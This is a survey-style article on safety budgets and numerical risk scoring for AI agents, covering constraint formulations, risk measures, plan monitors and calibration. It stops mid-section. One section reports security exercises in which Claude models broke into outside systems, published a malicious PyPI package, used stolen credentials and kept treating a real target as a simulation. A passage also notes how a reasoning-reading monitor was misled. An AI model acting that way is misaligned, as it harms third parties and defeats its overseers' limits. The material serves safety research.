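# Explicit risk modelling and safety budgets in AI agent planning

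## Costs, risks and budgets in an agent's plan

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. Most agents today are large language models with access to software tools, so their actions include running commands, editing files and sending email. Some of these actions can do irreversible harm. Explicit risk modelling means estimating in numbers, while the agent plans and acts, how bad an action's outcome might be, how likely that outcome is, and how much risk the agent has already taken on the current task. A safety budget is a fixed allowance of risk. When the agent has used it up, the agent or the software around it stops the task or looks for another plan.

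The mathematics of safety budgets is older than language models. Control engineers plan under limits on the probability of failure, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns behaviour from rewards, have long trained systems under a cap on expected harm. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups applied these ideas to language-model agents. How useful a safety budget is for these agents depends on whether it limits the average harm, the probability of harm, the worst cases or the harm in every single run, and on how closely the estimated harm matches the real harm.

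### The agent loop

The AI company Anthropic makes the Claude models and software for building agents on them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. The documentation for Anthropic's agent software gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests for one file of a program. The model first calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again. Once they pass, it answers in plain text, which ends the loop.

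The model acts on the files only by writing tool calls, which the surrounding software executes before passing back the results. Developers can add code that blocks a call before it runs. The run can continue after a blocked call, because the model receives a rejection message in place of a result and typically tries a different approach. A risk limit can therefore use the replanning that is already part of the ordinary loop.

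Risk can enter this loop as a number at four points: scoring, the choice among plans, the check before execution, and training.

Scoring assigns an amount of harm to a proposed action. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. A set of rules checks the tool's name and arguments, patterns typical of personal data and secrets, and whether the call reaches an outside target. A language model then rates the same call in the context of the task so far. The other three points all need such a score, so an error in scoring affects each of them.

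A system can compare or reject whole plans before it acts on them. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that simulates how its plans might fail and discards unsafe sequences of actions. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a structured plan before any tool runs, then approves it, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or sends it back for revision. Anthropic gave this job to the user by adding a "Plan Mode" to its coding agent, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan at the start, because users sometimes stop paying attention when asked to approve many actions one at a time.

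A guardrail works later, checking proposed actions one at a time. The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026) returns "pass", "hold" or "block" before the agent executes each action. It returns "hold" when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over earlier steps.

Safety budgets can also be applied during training. In *Safety as a Budget* (2026), a model that answers questions about images learns to maximise a reward under two budgets. One caps the average rate of substantive help with harmful requests. The other caps the average rate of refusals on harmless ones, since a model could meet the first budget by refusing everything. Budgets like these influence what the model tends to do but do not block any particular answer.

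*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's operation more finely, into five stages (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn), and assigns controls across them, from filters on incoming text to permission gates on tools. Most of these controls are yes-or-no checks, so they don't provide the amounts that a budget needs.

### State, action, run and cost

The formal vocabulary comes from Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.

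The *state* $s_t$ is everything at step $t$ that affects what happens next, including which files exist, who needs them, and what permissions the agent holds. An agent usually sees only part of the state, through observations such as the output of a command, and has to infer the rest. Pan and colleagues therefore define a working substitute that consists of the user's request and the agent's observations and costs so far. An *action* $a_t$ is one move by the agent, usually a tool call. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, learned or written, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *run* or trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, is the sequence of states and actions from the request to the end of the task.

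Each step can earn a *reward*, which measures progress on the task, and incur a *cost* $c(s_t, a_t) \ge 0$, which measures harm. The total cost of a run is the sum over its steps:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)$$

The same policy can produce different runs from the same request, because language models usually pick words partly at random and tools and websites return different things on different days. This makes $C(\tau)$ a random variable, and a designer has to decide which feature of its distribution to limit.

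A designer also chooses whether to keep reward and cost separate. If the agent maximises reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, a large enough reward would justify any harm. A separate limit on cost prevents this.

Suppose an agent must free space on a shared server, and destroying files that somebody still needs has a cost of 100. The agent's three possible plans are to delete old files immediately, to archive them and check before deleting, and to ask the owner.

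| Plan | Value for the task | Possible costs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete at once | 10 | 100 with probability 2%, otherwise 0 | 2 |
| B: archive and check first | 8 | 100 with probability 0.1%, otherwise 1 | 1.099 |
| C: ask the owner | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The expected cost of a plan is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. For plan A that is $0.02 \times 100 = 2$, and for plan B it is $0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.099$.

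### Four kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety limit into a decision problem. Some apply to each step separately. For whole runs, three of the survey's formulations matter most here, along with a limit on tail risk from research on financial risk.

**Expected total cost.** The average cost over many runs must stay at or below a budget $d$:

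$$\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d$$

A decision process with this limit is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Solvers usually handle the limit by adding a penalty for cost to the objective and increasing it while the average cost is over budget. Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses this form, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both. Its weakness is that low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones in the average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Even if a quarter of all runs had a cost of 100, the average would still be within the limit. *Physical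 AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, also warns that an expected budget guarantees nothing about an individual run.

**Probability of harm.** A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens at all. The designer declares a set of unsafe states, and the probability that a run enters any of them, at any step, must stay at or below $\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta$$

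If a cost of 100 counts as harm, the policy from Tetteh and Fleming's example has a harm probability of 10%, and a limit of 5% would exclude it. However, the constraint doesn't account for severity, so if losing one file and losing the whole disk both count as harm, they count the same.

**The tail of the cost distribution.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst given share $\alpha$ of outcomes, and a tail limit keeps that average within budget:

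$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du \le d$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at quantile $u$, roughly the cost that a share $u$ of runs does not exceed. In the same example, CVaR for the worst tenth of runs is 100, while the mean over all runs is 10. The meaning of $\alpha$ varies between papers. Tetteh and Fleming write $\alpha = 0.1$ for the worst 10%, whereas Pan and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the point where the tail begins, so their $\alpha = 0.95$ refers to the worst 5%.

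**The cost of every single run.** The strictest form allows no exceptions, apart from events of probability zero:

$$\Pr\big(C(\tau) \le d\big) = 1$$

Three of these limits can be ordered by strictness when they share the same $d$. If every run stays within $d$, so does the average of the worst runs, and if the average of the worst runs is within $d$, so is the average of all runs. The reverse implications do not hold. The chance constraint has no place in this ordering because its unsafe states need not correspond to any particular total cost.

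The strictest limit excludes any policy with even a remote chance of a high-cost mistake. An agent that can delete files or send messages nearly always has some chance of making one, unless it does nothing. Software can stop a run once its recorded cost reaches the budget, but this limits only the recorded cost.

### Safety budgets and budgets of money, tokens or steps

Most budgets in current agent software limit dollars, steps or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), not harm. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a larger system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran undetected for eleven days and cost $47,000. Ye and Tan propose a contract that sets a budget for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5, and ends the run when any one runs out. All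 eight agent frameworks they compared already offered caps on iterations and running time.

Software can count these resources exactly. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to stay within such budgets. In their set-up, an action's cost is one for a step budget, its length in tokens for a token budget, and the number of calls executed for a call budget. After each turn the software subtracts the action's cost, $\kappa(a_t)$, from the remaining budget, $b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$, and reports the new figure to the agent.

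A safety budget uses the same subtraction. Pan and colleagues define the remaining budget as $B_t = B - C_t$, the full allowance minus the cost charged so far, and compare the estimated risk of each new step with what remains. A log records how many tokens a model produced but not how much harm an email did, so $C_t$ has to be estimated, in this case from the rules and the language-model scorer described above. If the scorer charges 2 for a leak that deserved 100, the agent stays within budget even though the data has leaked. *Safety as a Budget* explicitly notes the equivalent problem in training, where its budget acts on the rate that the scorer reports for the training prompts.

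Classical safe reinforcement learning mostly avoids this difficulty because its test environments define the cost explicitly. In the simulated walking and running tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, the cost is one for every time step above a speed limit, and the speed is available directly from the simulator. Good results on these tasks show that an algorithm can respect a cost it can measure, but not how well it would do if the cost were another model's judgment. The 2% for plan A in the server example is also stipulated, and a real agent would need a source for that figure.

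Anthropic's agent software compares spending with the user's dollar cap only after each response arrives, because it doesn't have the token count until then. A run can therefore exceed the cap by the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. Overspending in this way is a minor nuisance, and the documentation advises leaving some headroom. But a single action that exceeds a limit on harm may be disastrous, so a safety budget has to count an action's harm before the action runs. This requires a forecast of the harm as well as a scale for measuring it.

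### Why rules on single actions miss harm

A simpler design would apply a fixed threshold to each action without keeping a running total. This can fail because small risks add up. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of harm, each looks acceptable alone, but the chance of at least one harmful event over fifty steps is about 39%.

Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note, and later emails the note outside the organisation. The agent is permitted to read the certificate, and writing notes and sending email are routine, but this email is a leak because it contains private data from the certificate.

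Yu and colleagues also point out that an agent can stay within a limit on the rate of harmful steps while many of its runs still do harm. Suppose a run of twenty actions contains one harmful action, and the monitor labels it correctly. The rate of harmful steps is 5%, which may satisfy the limit, yet the run did harm. They tested this on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain planted instructions meant to divert the agent from its task. A gate tuned to limit the harmful-step rate kept that rate within its budget, but at three of the four settings they report, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). This gate judged each action without its history, while most of the run-level gates had some or all of the earlier steps, so the difference in units may not fully explain the difference in their results. But a single harmful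 action makes up a smaller fraction of a longer run, regardless of what the gate can read.

A budget shared across the run limits accumulated risk, because each small risk score reduces what is left for later steps. The budget alone does not catch the leaked certificate. If the scorer assigns no risk to the read or the note and very little to the email, the total stays low. To score the email correctly when the agent is about to send it, the scorer's input must include the earlier read.

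## Estimating how risky an action is

Before software can count an action against a safety budget, it needs a number for the harm the action might do. The standard score is expected harm, or likelihood times severity, which is 2 for deleting the old files at once in the server example. An action that is certain to cause 2 units of harm gets the same score. The two actions are interchangeable under a limit on average harm, but not under a limit on the probability of harm or on the worst cases, so a scorer for those limits has to report likelihood and severity separately.

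Developers rarely have failure statistics for individual tool calls, so they use substitutes. The simplest is to assign each tool a fixed risk tier, such as low for reading files and high for deleting them. Tiers are quick to apply and easy to audit, but deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database fall into the same tier unless a rule also checks the arguments. Tiers also only rank actions, so before subtracting them from a budget or using them as penalties, a developer must decide how many low-risk actions equal one high-risk action.

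A classifier can instead learn from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, or a language model can act as judge and rate the action against a written rubric. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model judge that gives a safety score from 0 to 3 based on both likelihood and severity. Such judges can handle free text and unusual situations, and they often agree with people on finished runs. In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the judge matched the human verdict on 202 of the 210 runs on which two human reviewers agreed. But judging a finished run is easier than judging an action before its results are known, and a score from 0 to 3 is again only a rank.

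### NEXUS step by step

Hossain and colleagues combined rules with a learned score in NEXUS, their monitor for whole plans. The agent submits its plan as a list of steps, each with a tool, its arguments, the permissions it needs, and flags for irreversible or sensitive operations. Nine rules check for problems such as a missing permission or a wildcard in a file operation, and assign each violation a severity of low, medium, high or critical. An inspector also searches the arguments for passwords, sensitive paths and suspicious web addresses.

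For the learned score, NEXUS reduces the plan $P$ to nine features, $\phi(P)$. Six are amounts: the number of steps, the numbers of file, database and network steps, the number of different tool categories, and the estimated resource cost. The other three record whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. Logistic regression gives each feature a learned weight, adds them up, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

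$$z = w^\top \phi(P) + b, \qquad p_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

These raw scores were overconfident in the middle of the range. Hossain and colleagues corrected them with Platt scaling, which fits two further numbers, $A$ and $B$, on examples held back from the first fit (here 60 plans) and replaces the raw score with

$$\rho(P) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Az+B)}}$$

To measure calibration, they sorted the test plans into 15 bins by score. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean score in a bin, $\bar\rho_k$, and the share of its plans that were really unsafe, $\bar y_k$, weighted by the number of plans in the bin:

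$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{15} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar\rho_k - \bar y_k\big|$$

Platt scaling cut this error from 0.085 to 0.013. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reached 0.012, but the researchers considered it more likely to overfit 60 examples. The test set had only 128 plans, fewer than nine per bin on average, so the 0.001 difference between the two methods means little.

NEXUS then works down a list of conditions and stops at the first that applies. It blocks a plan with two or more critical violations. With exactly one, it blocks the plan if $\rho \ge 0.75$ and otherwise asks the user. For a high-severity violation it also asks the user, and for a medium-severity one it sends the plan back for revision. If none of these conditions applies but $\rho \ge 0.70$, it asks the user. It allows all other plans.

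Hossain and colleagues generated their data, 428 synthetic plans, from nine templates. They report 300 training plans, 128 test plans and 63 validation plans for choosing the thresholds. The training and test plans already add up to 428, so it is unclear where the validation plans came from. On the test set, NEXUS stopped or questioned 97 of 103 unsafe plans and 1 of 25 safe ones.

The rules alone gave exactly the same split. The learned score alone caught only 38% of the unsafe plans, but it helped choose the response. In 35 cases it changed the response from asking the user to blocking the plan, correctly each time, and it raised the share of plans that got the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%.

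A well-calibrated risk score can still be a poor detector of unsafe plans. About 80% of the test plans were unsafe, so a scorer that gave every plan 0.80 would have had almost no calibration error, but it could not have distinguished safe plans from unsafe ones.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Real agents mostly do harmless work, so the share of unsafe plans in use should be far below 80%. If a share $\pi$ of plans is harmful, and a monitor flags a share $q$ of harmful plans and a share $f$ of harmless ones, the chance that a flagged plan is really harmful is

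$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{q\,\pi}{q\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The test results for NEXUS give $q = 97/103 \approx 94\%$ and $f = 1/25 = 4\%$. If one plan in a thousand is harmful, a monitor with these rates flags about 94 of the 100 harmful plans in every 100,000. It also flags about 3,996 of the 99,900 harmless plans, so only 2.3% of its alarms are real, compared with 97 of 98 on the test set. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless plan in a thousand.

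A sample of 25 safe plans is too small to show whether a monitor is that precise, since one false alarm in 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 20%. On a harder set of 200 plans, which did not follow the vocabulary of the rules, NEXUS stopped or questioned 16 of the 35 safe plans. GPT-4o, used as a judge, had a higher F1 score on this set (0.956 against 0.881), which combines the share of unsafe plans caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But it took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS took 0.2 milliseconds.

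The change in base rate also makes the scores miscalibrated. On a benchmark where 80% of plans are unsafe, a score of 0.70 marks a plan as slightly safer than average. If harmful and harmless plans each look the same in deployment as they did in the benchmark, but only one plan in a thousand is harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of harm of about 0.06%. A budget that counted this plan as 0.70 expected harms would overstate its risk more than a thousandfold, and the agent would soon use up the budget and have to stop. Anyone who uses such a score in a budget therefore has to recalibrate it on the agent's real traffic, where confirmed harms are scarce.

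### How well agents recognise danger unaided

An agent with good judgment would need less outside scoring. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the judgment of robot planners in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Their benchmark has 12,279 tasks, such as putting down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, whereas putting it in a drawer is safe. The model gets a description of the situation but no list of dangerous actions, and a program checks whether its plan works and whether it triggers a danger.

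In a test of 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks, the best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of them, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but nearly one in five of its working plans was still dangerous. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working plans were dangerous.

Among the 18 open models, which ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to the share of working plans. It added only 4.5 points to what Zhang and colleagues call safety intention, the share of plans that avoid danger whether or not they would work. With $F$ for the share of working plans and $SI$ for safety intention, the share of tasks that a model completed safely was very close to the product:

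$$S \approx F \times SI$$

About $F \times (1 - SI)$ of tasks therefore end in a plan that works and does harm. If safety intention ($SI$) stays at 50% while $F$ rises from 50% to 100%, safe and harmful completions both double from 25% to 50%. Larger size alone did little to raise $SI$ in the open models, but three proprietary reasoning models reached 71% to 81%, so the flat trend does not hold for all models.

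LPS-Bench tests agents that operate a computer through tools. Chen and colleagues ran 13 models on its 570 cases, some involving an attacker and others an ordinary user. In one ordinary case, the user wants tickets for "the product leads", paid for with the card "we used last time". The user doesn't name the leads, and the browser holds several saved cards. Agents passed if they asked for clarification, but most guessed. The average safe rate on benign but ambiguous requests like this one was 7.35%, compared with 27% to 39% for the five types of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model overall, averaged 95.8% under attack and 5.9% on ambiguous requests.

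These rates can vary a good deal with the cases and the run. In a fresh run on ten of the ambiguous cases, the same model was safe in 60%. Chen and colleagues also tried telling agents to look for ambiguity and wait for confirmation, which helped only some models. The risk lies in the agent's assumption about what the user meant. A score for the final action would probably miss it, because a booking with a valid card looks routine.

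### Knowing a risk and acting on it

According to Tang and colleagues, such failures usually happen even though the model knows, in general terms, that the action is risky. They collected 328 runs with a risky action from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates the responses of real tools, and used each run in three tests. All nine models answered correctly more than 98% of the time when asked in general terms whether such an action was risky. When shown the actual run, they recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When they had to continue the run from just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

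The design somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong. Every case was also risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have passed the first two tests. But the models' ability to spot risks was still usable. In a second experiment, an "abstractor" first rewrote the run as a short general description, closer to the questions that the models had answered well. The same model also served as a verifier that criticised each proposed action and sent risky ones back to the agent. The table gives the share of the 328 cases in which the agent acted safely.

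| Agent's model | No safety instructions | Safety instructions | Verifier with abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Mean of all eight models tested | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

Helpfulness scores with the verifier stayed close to those with safety instructions alone, so it did not reduce risk by rejecting everything. One round of criticism gave most of the benefit. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and even with the verifier they took a risky action in about three cases out of ten.

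### Asking an agent for a probability

A safety budget needs a probability, which the verifier's verdict doesn't provide. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the probability of task success, though not of harm. Coding agents attempted 100 difficult changes to real software, and a second agent built on the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success. After reviewing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% of its attempts had succeeded. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% when the true rate was 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%.

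Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, recalibrating the estimates with Platt scaling worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. But Platt scaling could not make the estimates better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, the standard reviewer gave the successful one the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%. After recalibration, such estimates are close to the overall success rate for every task, so they are right on average but nearly useless for deciding which run to stop.

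Estimates made during the work had a similar flaw. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2 Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Kaddour and colleagues did not test predictions of harm, but when an agent is this confident that its plan will work, its estimate of the probability that the plan will go wrong is doubtful.

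### Letting the agent quit

An agent that cannot quantify a risk may still recognise that it should stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models an explicit option to quit in the 144 ToolEmu scenarios. When the prompt only mentioned the option, safety rose by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. When the prompt required the agent to quit if it lacked information or could not rule out bad consequences, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

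Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the scenarios, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-4o quit 58% and its safety score rose almost as much, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The Llama models quit less than 8% of the time, and their scores hardly changed. The small average drop in helpfulness is also partly due to the test. ToolEmu's requests deliberately leave out important details and its simulated tools are designed to provoke mistakes, so quitting is often the right answer, and the agents' helpfulness was already low. Bonagiri and colleagues did not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

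### Discounted evidence in Anthropic's security tests

The lack of an option to quit also contributed to real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

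The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same tool outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged about 1% of them that way. The difference suggests that the model could interpret the evidence but was biased by the context of the run.

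The model also changed its probability estimate when questioned. Researchers replayed one point of the run and asked how likely it was that the target was real, and the model answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. On the scale of the server example, a 5% chance of a harm as serious as the lost files scores 5, more than twice the score for deleting at once.

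A higher estimate also did not reliably change what the model did. In replays from the point where it committed to the package, added evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed near 45%. The model gave up its original route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live host on the public internet. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier. A limit the agent must apply to itself is weak protection in such a run, even if the agent's estimate is good.

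Software that scores the agent's actions can inherit the same bias. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the model has acted, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught these behaviours.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. That rate fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator sent the model a direct note.

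An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, then tried to quit eight times. A fault in the test software kept the run going, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine. An unreleased research model from another case had a working quit command in replays, and it always stopped within four turns of losing its original target.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also judged Mythos 5's behaviour severe in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

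### Order, combination and context

Even a well-calibrated score for each action wouldn't capture how the actions affect each other. Copying a folder to a backup and then deleting the original is safe, but deleting the original first destroys the data. Both plans contain the same actions, so scores that ignore position give them the same total. NEXUS takes whole plans as input, but none of its nine features depends on the order of the steps, so both plans would get the same learned score.

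Failure to spot dangerous combinations of actions is easier to fix. Hossain and colleagues wrote 95 harmful sessions in which the danger builds up over several turns. In some, as in the leaked certificate case, the agent reads a sensitive file and later sends its contents outside. When NEXUS judged each turn separately, it missed the critical turn in all 95. The team then added a memory of the sensitive items the agent had seen, the permissions it had collected, its earlier unsafe attempts and its accumulated cost. With this memory, NEXUS caught all 95 and raised no alarms in 25 harmless sessions. This shows that the missing history caused the failures, but because the same team wrote both the sessions and the memory rules, it doesn't show how often the method would work in real use.

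Context also includes how far the agent should trust its tools. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) studies malicious tools that behave normally while the agent tries them out and do harm only on a later call. The same call, with the same arguments, can be safe with one tool and harmful with another that looks identical. The tools' earlier responses can distinguish them, for example if one returned a record that did not match the one requested. A scorer that receives only the proposed call cannot use that evidence, however well calibrated it is.

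## Putting risk into the objective

Once an agent has a harm score for each of its options, it still needs a rule for trading harm against progress on the task. The simplest rule multiplies a plan's expected cost by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the plan's value $V$:

$$J = V - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much value the agent must gain to accept one more unit of expected harm. At $\lambda = 2.5$, it must gain at least 2.5 units. In the server example, the scores are $10 - 2\lambda$ for deleting at once (plan A), $8 - 1.099\lambda$ for archiving and checking first (plan B), and 5 for asking the owner (plan C). Plan A is best below a weight of about 2.22, plan B between 2.22 and 2.73, and plan C above that. Raising the weight from 2.2 to 2.8 changes the agent from one that deletes files without checking to one that asks the owner first.

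The harm estimate matters just as much. If plan B's chance of destroying needed files were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, its expected cost would rise only from 1.099 to 1.198, but it would then be best only for weights between about 2.494 and 2.504. Some training methods adjust the weight automatically until the expected cost fits a budget, so the developer doesn't have to guess the weight but still has to estimate the cost.

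### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

A designer who worries mainly about disasters can replace the expected cost with CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes. For plan A, the worst 5% consists of the 2% that cost 100 and another 3% that cost nothing, so the average is $(0.02 \times 100)/0.05 = 40$. For plan B it is $(0.001 \times 100 + 0.049 \times 1)/0.05 = 2.98$, and for plan C it is 0. With a weight of 1, the scores are −30, 5.02 and 5, so plan B beats plan C by 0.02. Plan A would win easily under expected cost with the same weight.

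Plan B would lose its lead to plan C if its chance of disaster were 0.102% rather than 0.1%, and telling those two rates apart would take millions of recorded runs. Tail measures depend heavily on the rare events that developers know least about.

CVaR also ignores everything outside the tail. Spectral risk measures are a broader family that can take all outcomes into account while giving the worse ones more weight:

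$$M_\phi(C) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is again the cost at quantile $u$. The weighting function $\phi$ is never negative, never falls as outcomes get worse, and integrates to 1. A flat $\phi$ gives the ordinary mean, and a $\phi$ that is zero except over the worst 5% gives CVaR. A designer can also mix the two, for example by averaging them. Pan and colleagues use a spectral measure in their budgeted agent.

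The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility applies a similar idea to gains and losses together. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) explains it with a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100, for an average of 50. A risk-averse agent starts from the worst outcome, −100, and weights the extra 300 from winning by less than its probability of 0.5, in this example by $0.5^2$. The bet is then worth $-100 + 0.25 \times 300 = -25$, so the agent declines it.

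Exponential utility transforms the costs and leaves the probabilities alone. Large costs grow exponentially before the averaging, and a logarithm then converts the result back into units of cost:

$$\rho_\theta(C) = \frac{1}{\theta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big]$$

The parameter $\theta > 0$ sets the degree of caution. When $\theta$ is close to zero, the measure is roughly the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance, and as $\theta$ grows, the worst possible cost dominates. The table gives each plan's value minus its risk, with a weight of 1 throughout.

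| Risk measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 8.00 | 6.90 | 5 | A |
| Exponential, $\theta = 0.01$ | 6.62 | 6.83 | 5 | B |
| Average of expected cost and CVaR (worst 5%) | −11.00 | 5.96 | 5 | B |
| CVaR (worst 5%) | −30.00 | 5.02 | 5 | B |
| Exponential, $\theta = 0.05$ | −17.47 | 4.38 | 5 | C |

Every row uses the same probabilities and costs. An agent that reports only its final score therefore doesn't show how it chose to weigh risk, and that choice can matter more than its forecasts.

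### Plans that the agent later rejects

A tail measure has another problem when a task has several steps. Suppose the agent must restart the server before it can free any space, and the restart has a 5% chance of destroying needed files, which ends the task with a loss of 100. Calculated before the restart, the average loss in the worst 5% of runs is 100 whichever plan follows, because failed restarts alone make up that 5%. CVaR therefore doesn't penalise risks taken after the restart, so the planner chooses plan A for its higher value.

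Suppose the restart succeeds. The agent recalculates, finds the familiar tail costs of 40, 2.98 and 0, and prefers plan B. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the agent rejects its own plan even though it has learned nothing new about the files and its weight and tail share are unchanged.

Expected cost avoids this reversal because the failed restart adds the same amount to every plan. Exponential utility also avoids it if the designer applies it to cost minus value and keeps $\theta$ fixed. Because $e^{\theta(x+y)} = e^{\theta x}e^{\theta y}$, a cost already incurred multiplies the score of every remaining plan by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

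A designer using CVaR must choose whether the agent commits to its first plan or recalculates the tail risk at each step. If it commits, it will delete the files at a moment when doing so is far too risky by its own measure. Recalculating suits language-model agents because they already replan after every tool result, but the CVaR calculated at the start then no longer describes the runs the agent will produce.

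### Risk penalties for tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, turn risk tiers for tools into fixed penalties, which need no probabilities. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, decides which tools an agent can see at each step. A tool that only reads has a penalty of 0, one that makes reversible changes has 1, and one that sends, deletes, shares or pays has 4. The software searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal with the lowest score:

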